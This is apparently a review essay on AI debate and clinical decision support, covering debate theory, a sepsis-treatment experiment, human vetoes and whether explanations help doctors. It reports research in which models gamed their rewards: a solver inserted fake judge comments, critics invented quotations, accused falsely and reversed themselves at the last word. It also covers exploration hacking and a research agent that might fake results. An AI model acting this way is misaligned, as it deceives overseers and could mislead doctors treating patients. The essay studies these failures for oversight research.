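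The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computing power that takes, and that the judge checks their arguments without mistakes. The question must also break down into steps that the judge can check. The theorem does not guarantee that training will produce perfect play. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

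Later theory has removed some of these assumptions. In the original version, an honest debater might have to simulate an exponential number of steps to defend a true answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest debater who can use exponentially many. These versions also cover systems that involve chance, which the original procedure for checking simulations did not.

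A harder problem is that a debater may give a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can find with the computing power available. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) explain in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that such an *obfuscated argument* lets a dishonest debater force a draw in the classic game, because the opponent can't win by pointing to a flaw they can't locate. When this happens, lying is no harder than refuting the lie. A doctor may recognise the problem from a long differential diagnosis that seems wrong overall, although each step looks reasonable.

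Human judges create problems that don't arise when the judge is a polynomial-time program. People tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion, and an honest debater may need a premise that the judge rejects. Because a debate examines one line of argument at a time, Irving and colleagues also worry about conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence, as many do in medicine.

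### Two advocates for a patient with sepsis

Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, built something close to the pixel game for patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. Doctors must repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid to give these patients and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The researchers used hospital records of 18,585 patients, with 44 features describing the patient in each four-hour period, such as heart rate, urine output and age. The system chooses one of 25 actions, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels.

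The researchers first trained a baseline model on health outcomes alone. They then trained a second model to choose treatments that are also easy to justify. Whenever this model picks a treatment, a debate compares it with the baseline's choice for the same patient. Each treatment has an advocate, which argues by revealing the true values of the patient's features. The advocates take turns revealing one feature at a time until they have shown six of the 44, three each. A judge model sees only those six features and scores both treatments, and the higher score wins.

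For each decision, the model in training receives the reward

(1 − λ) × *r*(e) + λ × *r*(d)

Here *r*(e) is the environment reward, which tracks the patient's health. It is +15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies, with smaller amounts during treatment for changes in organ function and blood lactate. The debate reward, *r*(d), is +5 if the judge prefers the model's treatment, −5 if the judge prefers the baseline's, and 0 for a tie. The designer sets the weight of the debate reward, λ (lambda), between 0 (only the environment reward counts) and 1 (only the debate reward counts). The model learns to maximise the sum of these rewards over a patient's whole treatment, with later rewards counting slightly less.

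Choosing λ is a medical decision because it sets how much a patient's survival counts relative to winning debates. At λ = 0.25, turning a death into a survival adds 0.75 × 30 = 22.5 to the sum, and turning a lost debate into a won one adds 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. Ignoring the small discount on later rewards, turning nine lost debates into wins therefore adds as much as saving one patient, and nine is fewer than the 13 decisions in the average patient's record. At λ = 0.5, three debates are enough. Sukovic and Radanovic found a trade-off between pleasing the judge and estimated patient outcomes, although they describe the loss as small. They estimated those outcomes from old records, and no patient received a treatment that the model chose.

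An invented example shows what the opponent contributes. Suppose that three features bear on whether to give a vasopressor, and that the judge adds up the points for the features it sees. Low blood pressure favours the drug by 3 points, a high lactate level favours it by 1, and a heart problem counts against it by 4. The full record is therefore evenly balanced, with a total of 0. An advocate with no opponent shows only the two favourable features, so the judge's total is +4. In a debate with one feature per side, the advocate shows the low blood pressure (+3) and the opponent answers with the heart problem (−4), so the total is −1. The judge is still misled, and now leans against the drug, but the error is one point instead of four. With one more turn, the advocate could add the lactate level and bring the total to 0.

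Short debates do worse when one side's case consists of many small points. Suppose five features favour the drug by 1 each and one counts against it by 3, so the full record comes to +2. A debate with one feature per side ends at −2. A lone advocate who showed any two of the favourable features would give the judge the correct total. This example illustrates the worry about weak evidence and suggests that the limit on a debate's length can decide the outcome.

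To test the advocates, the researchers measured how often the judge preferred the clinician's actual treatment over a randomly chosen alternative in 1,000 cases. Guessing would score 50%.

| Who picked the six features | Judge preferred the clinician's treatment |
|---|---|
| Nobody (a random selection) | 65% |
| SHAP, a standard explanation method | about 70% |
| An advocate for the clinician's treatment, unopposed | nearly 90% |
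| An advocate trained without an opponent (three) and an adversary (three) | 38% |
| An advocate trained in debate (three) and an adversary (three) | about 85% |

The rise in the judge's accuracy from 65% to nearly 90% is less impressive than it looks, because the advocate picked all six features and the researchers had assigned it to the side they counted as correct. An equally skilled advocate for the other treatment might have raised the judge's error rate by as much.

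The results with an adversary are better evidence for debate. For each advocate, the researchers trained an adversary to persuade the judge to choose the other treatment. When the advocate had trained without an opponent, the judge did worse than guessing. When the advocates had trained in debate, the judge's accuracy stayed at about 85%, because they had learned to choose features that remained convincing after a reply. The difference was not due to the lone advocate having to show all its features before the adversary replied, since a version that took turns with the adversary did even worse.

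SHAP is meant to explain a model's output faithfully by estimating how much each feature contributed to it. The advocates are separate networks that learned to pick whatever evidence sways the judge, and a feature can be persuasive without having influenced the model's choice of treatment. Their evidence may therefore help a doctor judge the treatment but still give a false idea of why the model proposed it.

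A small neural network, not a human, judged all of these debates. It was trained on the assumption that the clinician's recorded action is always right, so the system can never show that a clinician made a mistake, which is one of the main things a hospital would want from an adviser. The random alternatives also make the test fairly easy, since some of the other 24 dose combinations would probably look odd to any doctor. A real dispute is more likely to be between two neighbouring doses.

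The roles also differ from those in the wrist case. Sukovic and Radanovic describe the agent as the "primary decision-maker" and the human as a verifier who checks whether its decisions are well supported. A doctor who reviews a dose the system has already chosen and given does not make the final decision. A hospital could adapt the design by showing a doctor both treatments and the six features before anyone acts, but the experiment provides no evidence of how well doctors would choose.

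### What training on verdicts rewards

The sepsis advocates can only select facts, but language models can also invent them and may learn to do so from a judge's verdicts.

A judge can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. A model rewarded for each acceptance then earns more reward by being right more often. But if the model learns a confident style during training that gets 95% of wrong answers accepted, it earns more reward by using that style than by working the problem out, and its reward keeps rising while its answers get worse. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, or *judge hacking* when the weakness lies in the judge.

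Judges can be too easily persuaded. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used consultants that were equally likely to be right or wrong, so a good judge should have agreed with them about half the time. The judge, an OpenAI language model called GPT-4-Turbo, agreed 72% of the time before the consultants had any training in persuasion.

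A critic can restore the incentive to be right. If its objections cut the acceptance of confident wrong answers from 95% to 30%, the answering model again earns the most reward by solving the problem. But the critic earns its reward whenever the judge rejects an answer, even a correct one, so it has its own incentive to mislead. Whether debate trains honest models depends on which incentive is stronger, and two groups tested that in 2026.

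### A critic that helped and a critic that cheated

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on a model's verdicts instead of a person's.) In the debate version, the model wrote a solution, then played the critic and attacked it. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder. The game differs a little from that of Irving and colleagues because the critic only attacks and need not defend a rival answer. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only for measurement.

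Without a critic, the solver soon learned to cheat, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. It inserted fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions, and about 90% of them contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed in line with the truth for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. Two percentage points is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak. In most real uses, people don't have the correct answers, so they wouldn't know when to stop training before the cheating took over.

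The critic did not become honest, however. The standard instructions told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved in the same way as a critic with instructions simply to attack. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. An instruction to be fair evidently has little force once the rewards pull the other way. (The same pressure worked in the researchers' favour when they told the solver to give wrong answers. Training soon taught it to ignore them and solve the problems.)

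The success also depended on word limits. In early trials without them, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost all problems because their length impressed the judge. Limits of between 50 and 150 words stopped this but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

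The debate became less stable when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic began making up quotations from the solution and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level of the ordinary debate with the stronger judge.

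In another test, which bears directly on the claim about lies, the researchers rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the true verdict, whichever it was. This critic improved slowly, although a separate version trained only to say whether solutions were right learned to do so reasonably well. Telling whether solutions were right was therefore easier to learn than convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its votes were too noisy to learn from.

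Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, found a starker case of a critic misleading the judge. They also used mathematics questions and a weaker judge. As in the DeepMind experiment, the solver's accuracy rose, and with the weak judge it beat a solver trained by consultancy. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions as the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the longer version of the game, where the critic spoke twice, it would first agree that the solution looked correct, then declare it wrong in its final statement, when the solver could no longer answer.

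Wells and colleagues attribute the critic's behaviour to the rules of the game, under which the critic gains only from rejection and has the last word. They suggest penalising the critic when the solver can show that its objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They do not know whether these changes would work or whether subtler tricks would follow. Debate's advantage over consultancy is tentative, because the published curves come from a single training run for each set-up and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts. The critic's behaviour is better established, since it also appeared with a stronger judge, though more slowly.

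The two experiments agree more than their titles suggest, since in both the answers improved and the critic learned some bad habits. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, more capable models and a word limit, and their judge performed much better. A dishonest critic may be tolerable if the developer plans to discard it after training and use only the solver, as long as the solver keeps improving. It would be dangerous in a clinic that shows both sides to a doctor, because a critic that has learned to invent quotations from a patient's notes could mislead a tired doctor, who may not have time to check them.

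It is also uncertain how much of the benefit comes from training two opponents together. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many candidate statements and keeping those the judge scored highest. Longer debates resisted judge hacking better, but improving both sides did no better than improving the solver against a fixed critic. But in preliminary trials at DeepMind, fixed critics did no better than no critic. The two sets of experiments differ too much in tasks and methods to say which result is right.

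Debate between models without further training helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report this finding in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. If a doctor can already read an X-ray as well as the models can, their debate will give the doctor more to read but little new information.

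One of Carro and colleagues' own results challenges the idea that lies are harder to argue for than the truth. They had panels of three AI judges, all copies of one model, discuss a question after reading a debate. Judges who were alone in holding the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while judges who were alone in holding the wrong answer switched to the correct one 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. This is weak evidence about expert advocates, because the judges were talking among themselves and the researchers had planted false beliefs in half of them. Human judges in the same study did become more accurate after a debate.

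### What a safety case would require

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched one for an AI agent that is trained by debate, does research inside an AI company, and might sabotage the work, for instance by faking results. Their argument has four steps: training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play, a system at that point gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, continued training during use stops that share from growing, and the setting can tolerate that many errors.

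Each step depends on a condition that developers cannot yet guarantee. During training, a model might avoid certain winning arguments to keep its habits from changing, since training reinforces only the arguments it tries. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking* and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. The judges' mistakes must also be mostly random, so that they cancel out over many debates. Models can exploit a bias that judges share, as the critic that won by writing at length did.

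The game must also prevent models from winning with obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues rely on a new form of debate to do this, in which one model breaks its case into smaller claims and the other assigns each claim a probability. The method works only if small changes in those probabilities would not change the conclusion, and Buhl and colleagues do not know how often that holds for real questions. Guan and Hou later trained language models to play this game on questions about long texts in *When Debate Fails*. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still report misaligned incentives.

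The argument's most important condition for medicine is low stakes. The system can sometimes be wrong, but a few errors must not be able to do serious harm before retraining corrects them. If 1% of a research agent's actions are bad and it takes 200 actions before its next reset, about two will be bad. If effective sabotage takes 20 bad actions, the company is probably safe. A system for treating sepsis that has the same error rate and proposes 200 doses will also get about two wrong, but one wrong dose can kill a patient, and retraining the model afterwards cannot undo that.

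Buhl and colleagues state that their argument fails when stakes are high, and that even for low stakes it is not strong with current techniques. One of their early ideas for extending it is to have the system propose many candidate actions and subject them to debate before anyone carries one out. This would lower the error rate, but a single error could still cause harm. Their sketch also leaves out questions that involve value judgements, although the choice between a risky treatment and a milder one often depends on what the patient values.

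A system that only advises a doctor can still harm a patient if the doctor accepts a wrong dose. The research company in the sketch also has an advice-only system, a copy of the model that answers staff's questions and cannot run code. Buhl and colleagues say that this system would need a separate safety argument, covering manipulation of the staff, misleading advice and the decline in people's own performance when they rely on it too much. For the two wrong doses in 200, that argument would have to show that the doctor is likely to notice them, including when an advocate has argued well for each.

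## Why some prefer tested accuracy to explanations and human overrides

A doctor checking 200 doses, two of which are wrong, has to catch those two and leave the other 198 alone. Some researchers doubt that doctors can do both, or that a model's arguments help them do so. They would rather rely on tests of how often the model is right and how patients fare when a hospital uses it. Their position combines the milder claim that a well-tested model needs no explanation with the more radical claim that it may do better if nobody can overrule it. Many people accept the first claim but reject the second.

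### Treating a model like a drug

In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) calls the milder claim the *Validation View*. Under this view, a clinician may use a model's output if the model has passed the safety and reliability tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices. Under the rival *Explanation View*, the clinician also needs an explanation of why the model produced that output.

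Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies patients' moods. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) takes both examples from the philosopher Alex John London, whose argument it opposes. London adds that medical theories are often wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, and it took a series of trials to show that it didn't. He argues that because a plausible mechanism is such a poor guide, a doctor who picks a less accurate AI model for being easier to understand exposes patients to extra errors for little benefit. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the errors.

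Doctors can't always explain their decisions either. In *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of qualitative studies, one researcher describes clinicians as "black boxes too".

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers and found no consensus and no trend over six years. They mostly side with London. One of their arguments is that the best explainable model can at most equal the best model of any kind, since explainable models are a subset of all possible models. This is true but doesn't prove much, because developers never get to choose from all possible models. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, notes that studies have failed to find a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability in practice. Blackman and Veerapen's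 comparison with ordinary medicine is more persuasive. About half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, and by some estimates up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms.

The comparison with drugs is weak in one respect, because a model's accuracy may not carry over from one hospital to the next as a drug's effects usually do. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease surpassed expert ophthalmologists during its development, but in a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen reply that such problems call for openness about how developers trained and tested a model. They seem to be right about the lighting, since explaining each output would not have fixed it. But the example also shows that a hospital cannot simply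 rely on another hospital's test results.

Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some medical decisions, but objects to relying on it alone for decisions that doctor and patient are supposed to make together. If a model recommends that a patient with breast cancer have both breasts removed, the patient will want to know why this is better than a smaller operation, and the model's excellent test results don't explain that. The choice also depends on what the patient values, which no diagnosis or forecast can determine.

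### Accuracy in tests and results in use

Even if only outcomes matter, Buijsman argues, a model's accuracy is a poor guide to outcomes once a person must act on its output. Buijsman describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with advice from a model that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the model, they kept their first answer in 72% of cases. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate model did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, and spent less time and effort on the task.

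Hatherley and colleagues make a similar argument about medicine. They point out that a more accurate diagnosis does not guarantee a healthier patient, and that doctors who dislike black-box systems may not use them.

This reply refutes the case for installing a model on the strength of its accuracy score, but it is much weaker against the Validation View if we take the comparison with drugs seriously. Regulators approve a drug based on what happened to the patients who took it, not on how it worked in a test tube. By the same standard, a trial of an advisory model has to include the doctors who will use it. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, call for such evidence from clinical studies that link use of the system to better outcomes. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system produces better results despite people's difficulties with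 it, the argument from outcomes no longer counts against it.

But such a trial might show that the doctors make the results worse, and a defender of testing would then have to explain why doctors should keep their veto. Blackman and Veerapen would keep it. They think that fairness and European rights law rule out letting a black box decide alone, but that a black box is acceptable if a clinician weighs its output along with everything else. Their argument depends on the clinician, yet they also cite research in which clinicians struggled to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. Because their reasons for keeping the clinician concern rights, accuracy figures can't refute them, though the figures can show how many errors this safeguard prevents and how many it adds.

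### When the last word helps

Let *p* be the share of cases in which the model is right, *a* the share of its right advice that the person follows, and *r* the person's recovery rate when its advice is wrong. The accuracy of the person and model together is then

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*

The model alone would have an accuracy of *p*. If a person makes the final decision, accuracy rises by (1 − *p*)*r*, the errors that the person corrects, and falls by *p*(1 − *a*), the good advice that the person rejects.

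Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured all three quantities. They gave 80 science and engineering students ten questions each from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose hard questions and made sure that exactly six of the ten answers were right, so *p* was 0.60. They divided the students into four groups of 20 and showed three of the groups something in addition to the answers. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the model accuracy above which the model would do better alone, *r* / (*r* + 1 − *a*), if *a* and *r* stayed the same.

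| What students saw | Followed right advice (*a*) | Recovery rate (*r*) | Joint accuracy | Break-even model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 42% |
| Answer and the model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 44% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 53% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 81.5% |

Students who read the model's explanations had an overall accuracy of 0.60 × 0.892 + 0.40 × 0.475 = 0.725, well above the model's 0.60. The other three groups would have scored higher by copying the model. This result favors models that argue, because the explanations helped students both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. But the groups were small, and none worked without AI, so the experiment does not show how well the students would have done alone.

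The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles. In that study, 27 students answered alone, then saw a model's answer, and then saw a text or heat-map explanation of it. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer, and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, though the explanations made them more confident.

If the LSAT model had been right 95% of the time, with the same *a* and *r*, students who read its explanations would have scored 87.1% (0.95 × 0.892 + 0.05 × 0.475), about eight points below the model alone. In every 100 cases, they would have corrected 2.4 errors and rejected 10.3 right answers. Even if they had corrected every error, they would have scored only 89.7%. To match the model while correcting errors at the same rate *r*, they could have rejected at most one right answer in 40.

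Counting harm instead of errors could reverse this result. At *p* = 0.95, giving a veto to a doctor with the same *a* and *r* still prevents more harm than it causes if the errors the doctor catches are on average more than 4.3 times as harmful as the ones the doctor adds.

### What could change the sum

The assumption that *a* and *r* stay fixed is probably false, because people follow a model more once they have seen it succeed. In an experiment Buijsman describes, people who had seen a model be right 55% of the time later agreed with it about 75% of the time, while those who had seen it make no mistakes agreed 85 to 90% of the time. So *a* would probably rise with the model's accuracy, but perhaps not fast enough to keep overrides from adding errors. Overruling a faultless model in one case out of ten produces a 10% error rate.

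The recovery rate would fall if people stopped checking, as the recruiters apparently did, or if a better model's remaining mistakes were subtler. It would rise if those mistakes came mainly from the model lacking information that the doctor has, such as where the patient's wrist hurts. The rate also depends on how hard the cases are. Cohen and colleagues picked hard questions, and people would recognise more of the right answers for themselves if the questions were easier.

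Showing people the model's confidence does not solve the problem. In an interview published by MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, a researcher describes fact-checkers who saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone, and they sometimes overrode it even when its confidence was 95%.

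A hospital could instead let the model decide when it is confident and ask a doctor only when it is not. Cohen and colleagues tried a rule like this on the visual puzzles, and it scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students whose answers it used. They devised the rule after collecting the answers, so it still needs testing on new ones. The difficult cases also remain difficult when they reach a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence items, of which the model got 76 wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers did not meaningfully help on those 76, and people adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not.

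The wider evidence suggests that a person's last word helps most when the person is better at the task than the model. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered the results by 0.54 standard deviations. One pair of experiments with the same design illustrates the pattern:

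| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Explanations made no significant difference in these experiments, though nearly all the experiments predate today's language models. If the pattern holds, human vetoes will make results worse on more tasks as the models improve.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports an exception. People answered questions with the help of two AIs. Alone, they got slightly more than a third right. With the AIs they got 81.7%, more than the roughly 75% they would have scored by always picking the better AI for each question. Only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both AIs' answers. A much weaker partner can evidently improve the results by intervening rarely and at the right moments. Choosing between two advisers is a different task from accepting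 or rejecting the advice of one, and may be easier.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains mathematically why a person and an AI together can do worse than the AI alone. In its model, a person who weighs the AI's advice perfectly always improves on the AI alone, because the person knows something that the AI does not. But people may treat overlapping information as independent. For example, a doctor and a model may both suspect a fracture because of the same faint line on an X-ray. Their agreement should then add little confidence, but the doctor may count it as a second opinion. If people make this mistake, an AI above some level of capability does better alone. When the overlap is severe, the AI does better alone as soon as it is more capable than the person.

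### Arguments that persuade without explaining

A second objection to models that argue is that an argument can change a doctor's mind without accurately explaining how the model reached its recommendation. A model might recommend a cast because of a pattern in its training data and then write a paragraph about bone healing that had no part in the recommendation.

Many language models now write out a *chain of thought*, a series of apparent reasoning steps, before they answer, and some products show users the steps or a summary. Lack and colleagues argue that this text is an unreliable record of how the model reached its answer and that it encourages people to defer. They think the step-by-step wording first makes the system seem to reason, and then a widespread belief that machines are cleverer than people makes its reasoning seem worth following. In one medical study they cite, some participants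 who saw an explanation that contradicted known facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Lack and colleagues want developers and trainers to discourage people from asking models for reasons. Their paper reports no new experiment.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates AI answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Few of the participants could solve the problems, and half of the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

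| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and the full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and an argument that it was correct | 74.0% | 58.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade people without informing them. Their results for the chain of thought are slightly better than that conclusion suggests, because it led people to accept more right answers without changing how often they accepted wrong ones. But neither the chain of thought nor the arguments made people better at catching errors, and the arguments may have made them slightly worse.

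The participants' opinions of the explanations are more worrying. They said the argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought. Yet a different model had written the arguments afterwards, so they could not have been a record of how the first model reached its answers. Participants also judged answers less accurately when they found the chain of thought helpful. They accepted 86.7% of those answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful.

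### Checking the answer instead of the model

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, reply that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to someone making a decision, who needs an explanation that helps them check the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Its internal calculations would mean nothing to most people, but if it draws the route, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall, regardless of how the AI found it. Similarly, advice to press on a particular spot on the wrist can be useful to a doctor even if the model wrote it after producing the diagnosis.

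Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five, the explanations let people check the AI's answer, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did as well with just the AI's answers and confidence scores. Fok and Weld formed their theory to explain existing results, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Buijsman also has some evidence that explanations keep people alert. In one experiment he cites, a chatbot's accuracy fell partway through a series of puzzles, and people who had seen only its answers went on relying on it just as much. Explanations seemed to make this less likely.

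The reply fails when nobody can check the answer in time, and Fok and Weld say that this is true of most tasks, including the medical ones that researchers usually study. Even in the maze, a drawn route can prove that there is a way out but not that there is none. Similarly, a model that reports a fracture on an X-ray can point to it, but if it reports no fracture, the doctor must search the whole image to check. Long answers are also hard to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people accepted more of an AI's answers, including complex ones such as lists and summaries, when a language model's explanation came with them. The researchers suggest that people may take the easy answer when checking is hard.

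Human checking can also fail when every claim in an argument is correct. Blackman and Veerapen describe a model that learned from hospital records that asthma protects people with pneumonia. Patients with asthma had done better because hospitals gave them intensive care. A doctor who checked the records would have found the model's evidence correct, and might then have sent home a patient in danger. The unopposed advocate in the sepsis experiment posed a similar risk, since it could mislead a judge with only true facts about the patient.

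Faithful explanations are most valuable to the people who have to repair such a model. They need to know that it is using asthma as a sign of safety before they can correct it, and a persuasive explanation that left this out would only delay them. For a doctor treating a patient, a faithful explanation is not enough because, as Lack and colleagues note, it can accurately report how a model reached a wrong answer and still fail to make the user reject it.

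### What would change each side's mind

Few experiments compare all the alternatives. The LSAT study had no group without AI, and among the more than 100 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, only three divided the work between person and machine in advance. A better trial would use the same cases to compare the model alone, the person alone, the person with a recommendation, the person with a recommendation and an argument for it, and a model that passes only its low-confidence cases to a person. It would keep the model's real error rate instead of selecting cases so that it is wrong 40 or 50% of the time. Researchers can score the model's own diagnoses against later definitive ones without letting it treat anyone. Treatment decisions are much harder to score, because nobody sees what would have happened under the dose that the patient didn't get.

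Supporters of the human veto should become less confident in it if doctors who read a model's arguments do worse than the model alone, even when the trial counts dangerous errors more heavily than trivial ones. They could then still defend the veto as a patient's right, but not as a way to prevent errors. Sceptics should be less sure of their position if doctors who see a model's recommendation and its supporting arguments still outperform a model that is wrong only 5% of the time, in several hospitals and after enough months of use for the doctors to grow careless.

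## Whether hearing both sides makes people more accurate

An opposing advocate could expose an error that a person would miss after hearing a single persuasive argument. Researchers have tested this idea on students and members of the public, who judged arguments about short stories, COVID-19, technology and detective cases. These judges were usually more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. However, the comparison overstates debate's advantage because the consultants argued for a wrong answer about half the time, more often than any model a hospital would knowingly buy.

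### When only the advocates have read the text

The earliest results showed no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, asked people hard multiple-choice questions about long texts they had not read in full. Writers who knew each text supplied one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading the two arguments did not make people more accurate. The same group then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and people were still about as accurate without the arguments as with them.

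Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer, interactive debates. Two debaters who had read a science fiction story argued before a judge who had not. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about the story, could question the debaters, and decided when to stop. Debaters could support their claims with short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In the consultancies, a single advocate defended a randomly chosen answer.

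When the advocates were humans, mostly from a university debating team, judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that went wrong, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence.

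The advantage disappeared when GPT-4, now an old model, did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often in consultancies where it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than in those where it argued for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that debate will matter more as models become better at deception. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also hid the text from the judge, and people who judged its AI debaters got up to 88% of the questions right. In tests with model judges, accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive, because they improved most at arguing for wrong answers.

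The judges in the 2023 experiment were less good at knowing when they were right. Their score for each question was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability they gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. Someone who says 50% and stops at once scores −1, while someone who gives 95% to the wrong answer scores −4.3 before the penalty for continuing. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89. Judges in the other three conditions averaged between −1.16 and −1.24, so they would have scored better by saying 50% and stopping at once. They did this poorly even though they picked the right answer at least 74% of the time.

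In these experiments, the advocates also gave the judge evidence that the judge couldn't get any other way. A doctor who has the X-ray and the chart open has much less need for this. The difference is smaller when the chart runs to hundreds of pages, because the doctor doesn't have time to find all the evidence in it. A hospital could also mark quotations as these experiments did, so that a doctor could easily see which words really came from the patient's notes.

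### When the judge already has an opinion

The judges of the science fiction debates started with almost no opinion about the right answer, whereas doctors usually have one by the time they ask for advice. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) therefore chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already disagreed. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about it and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks.

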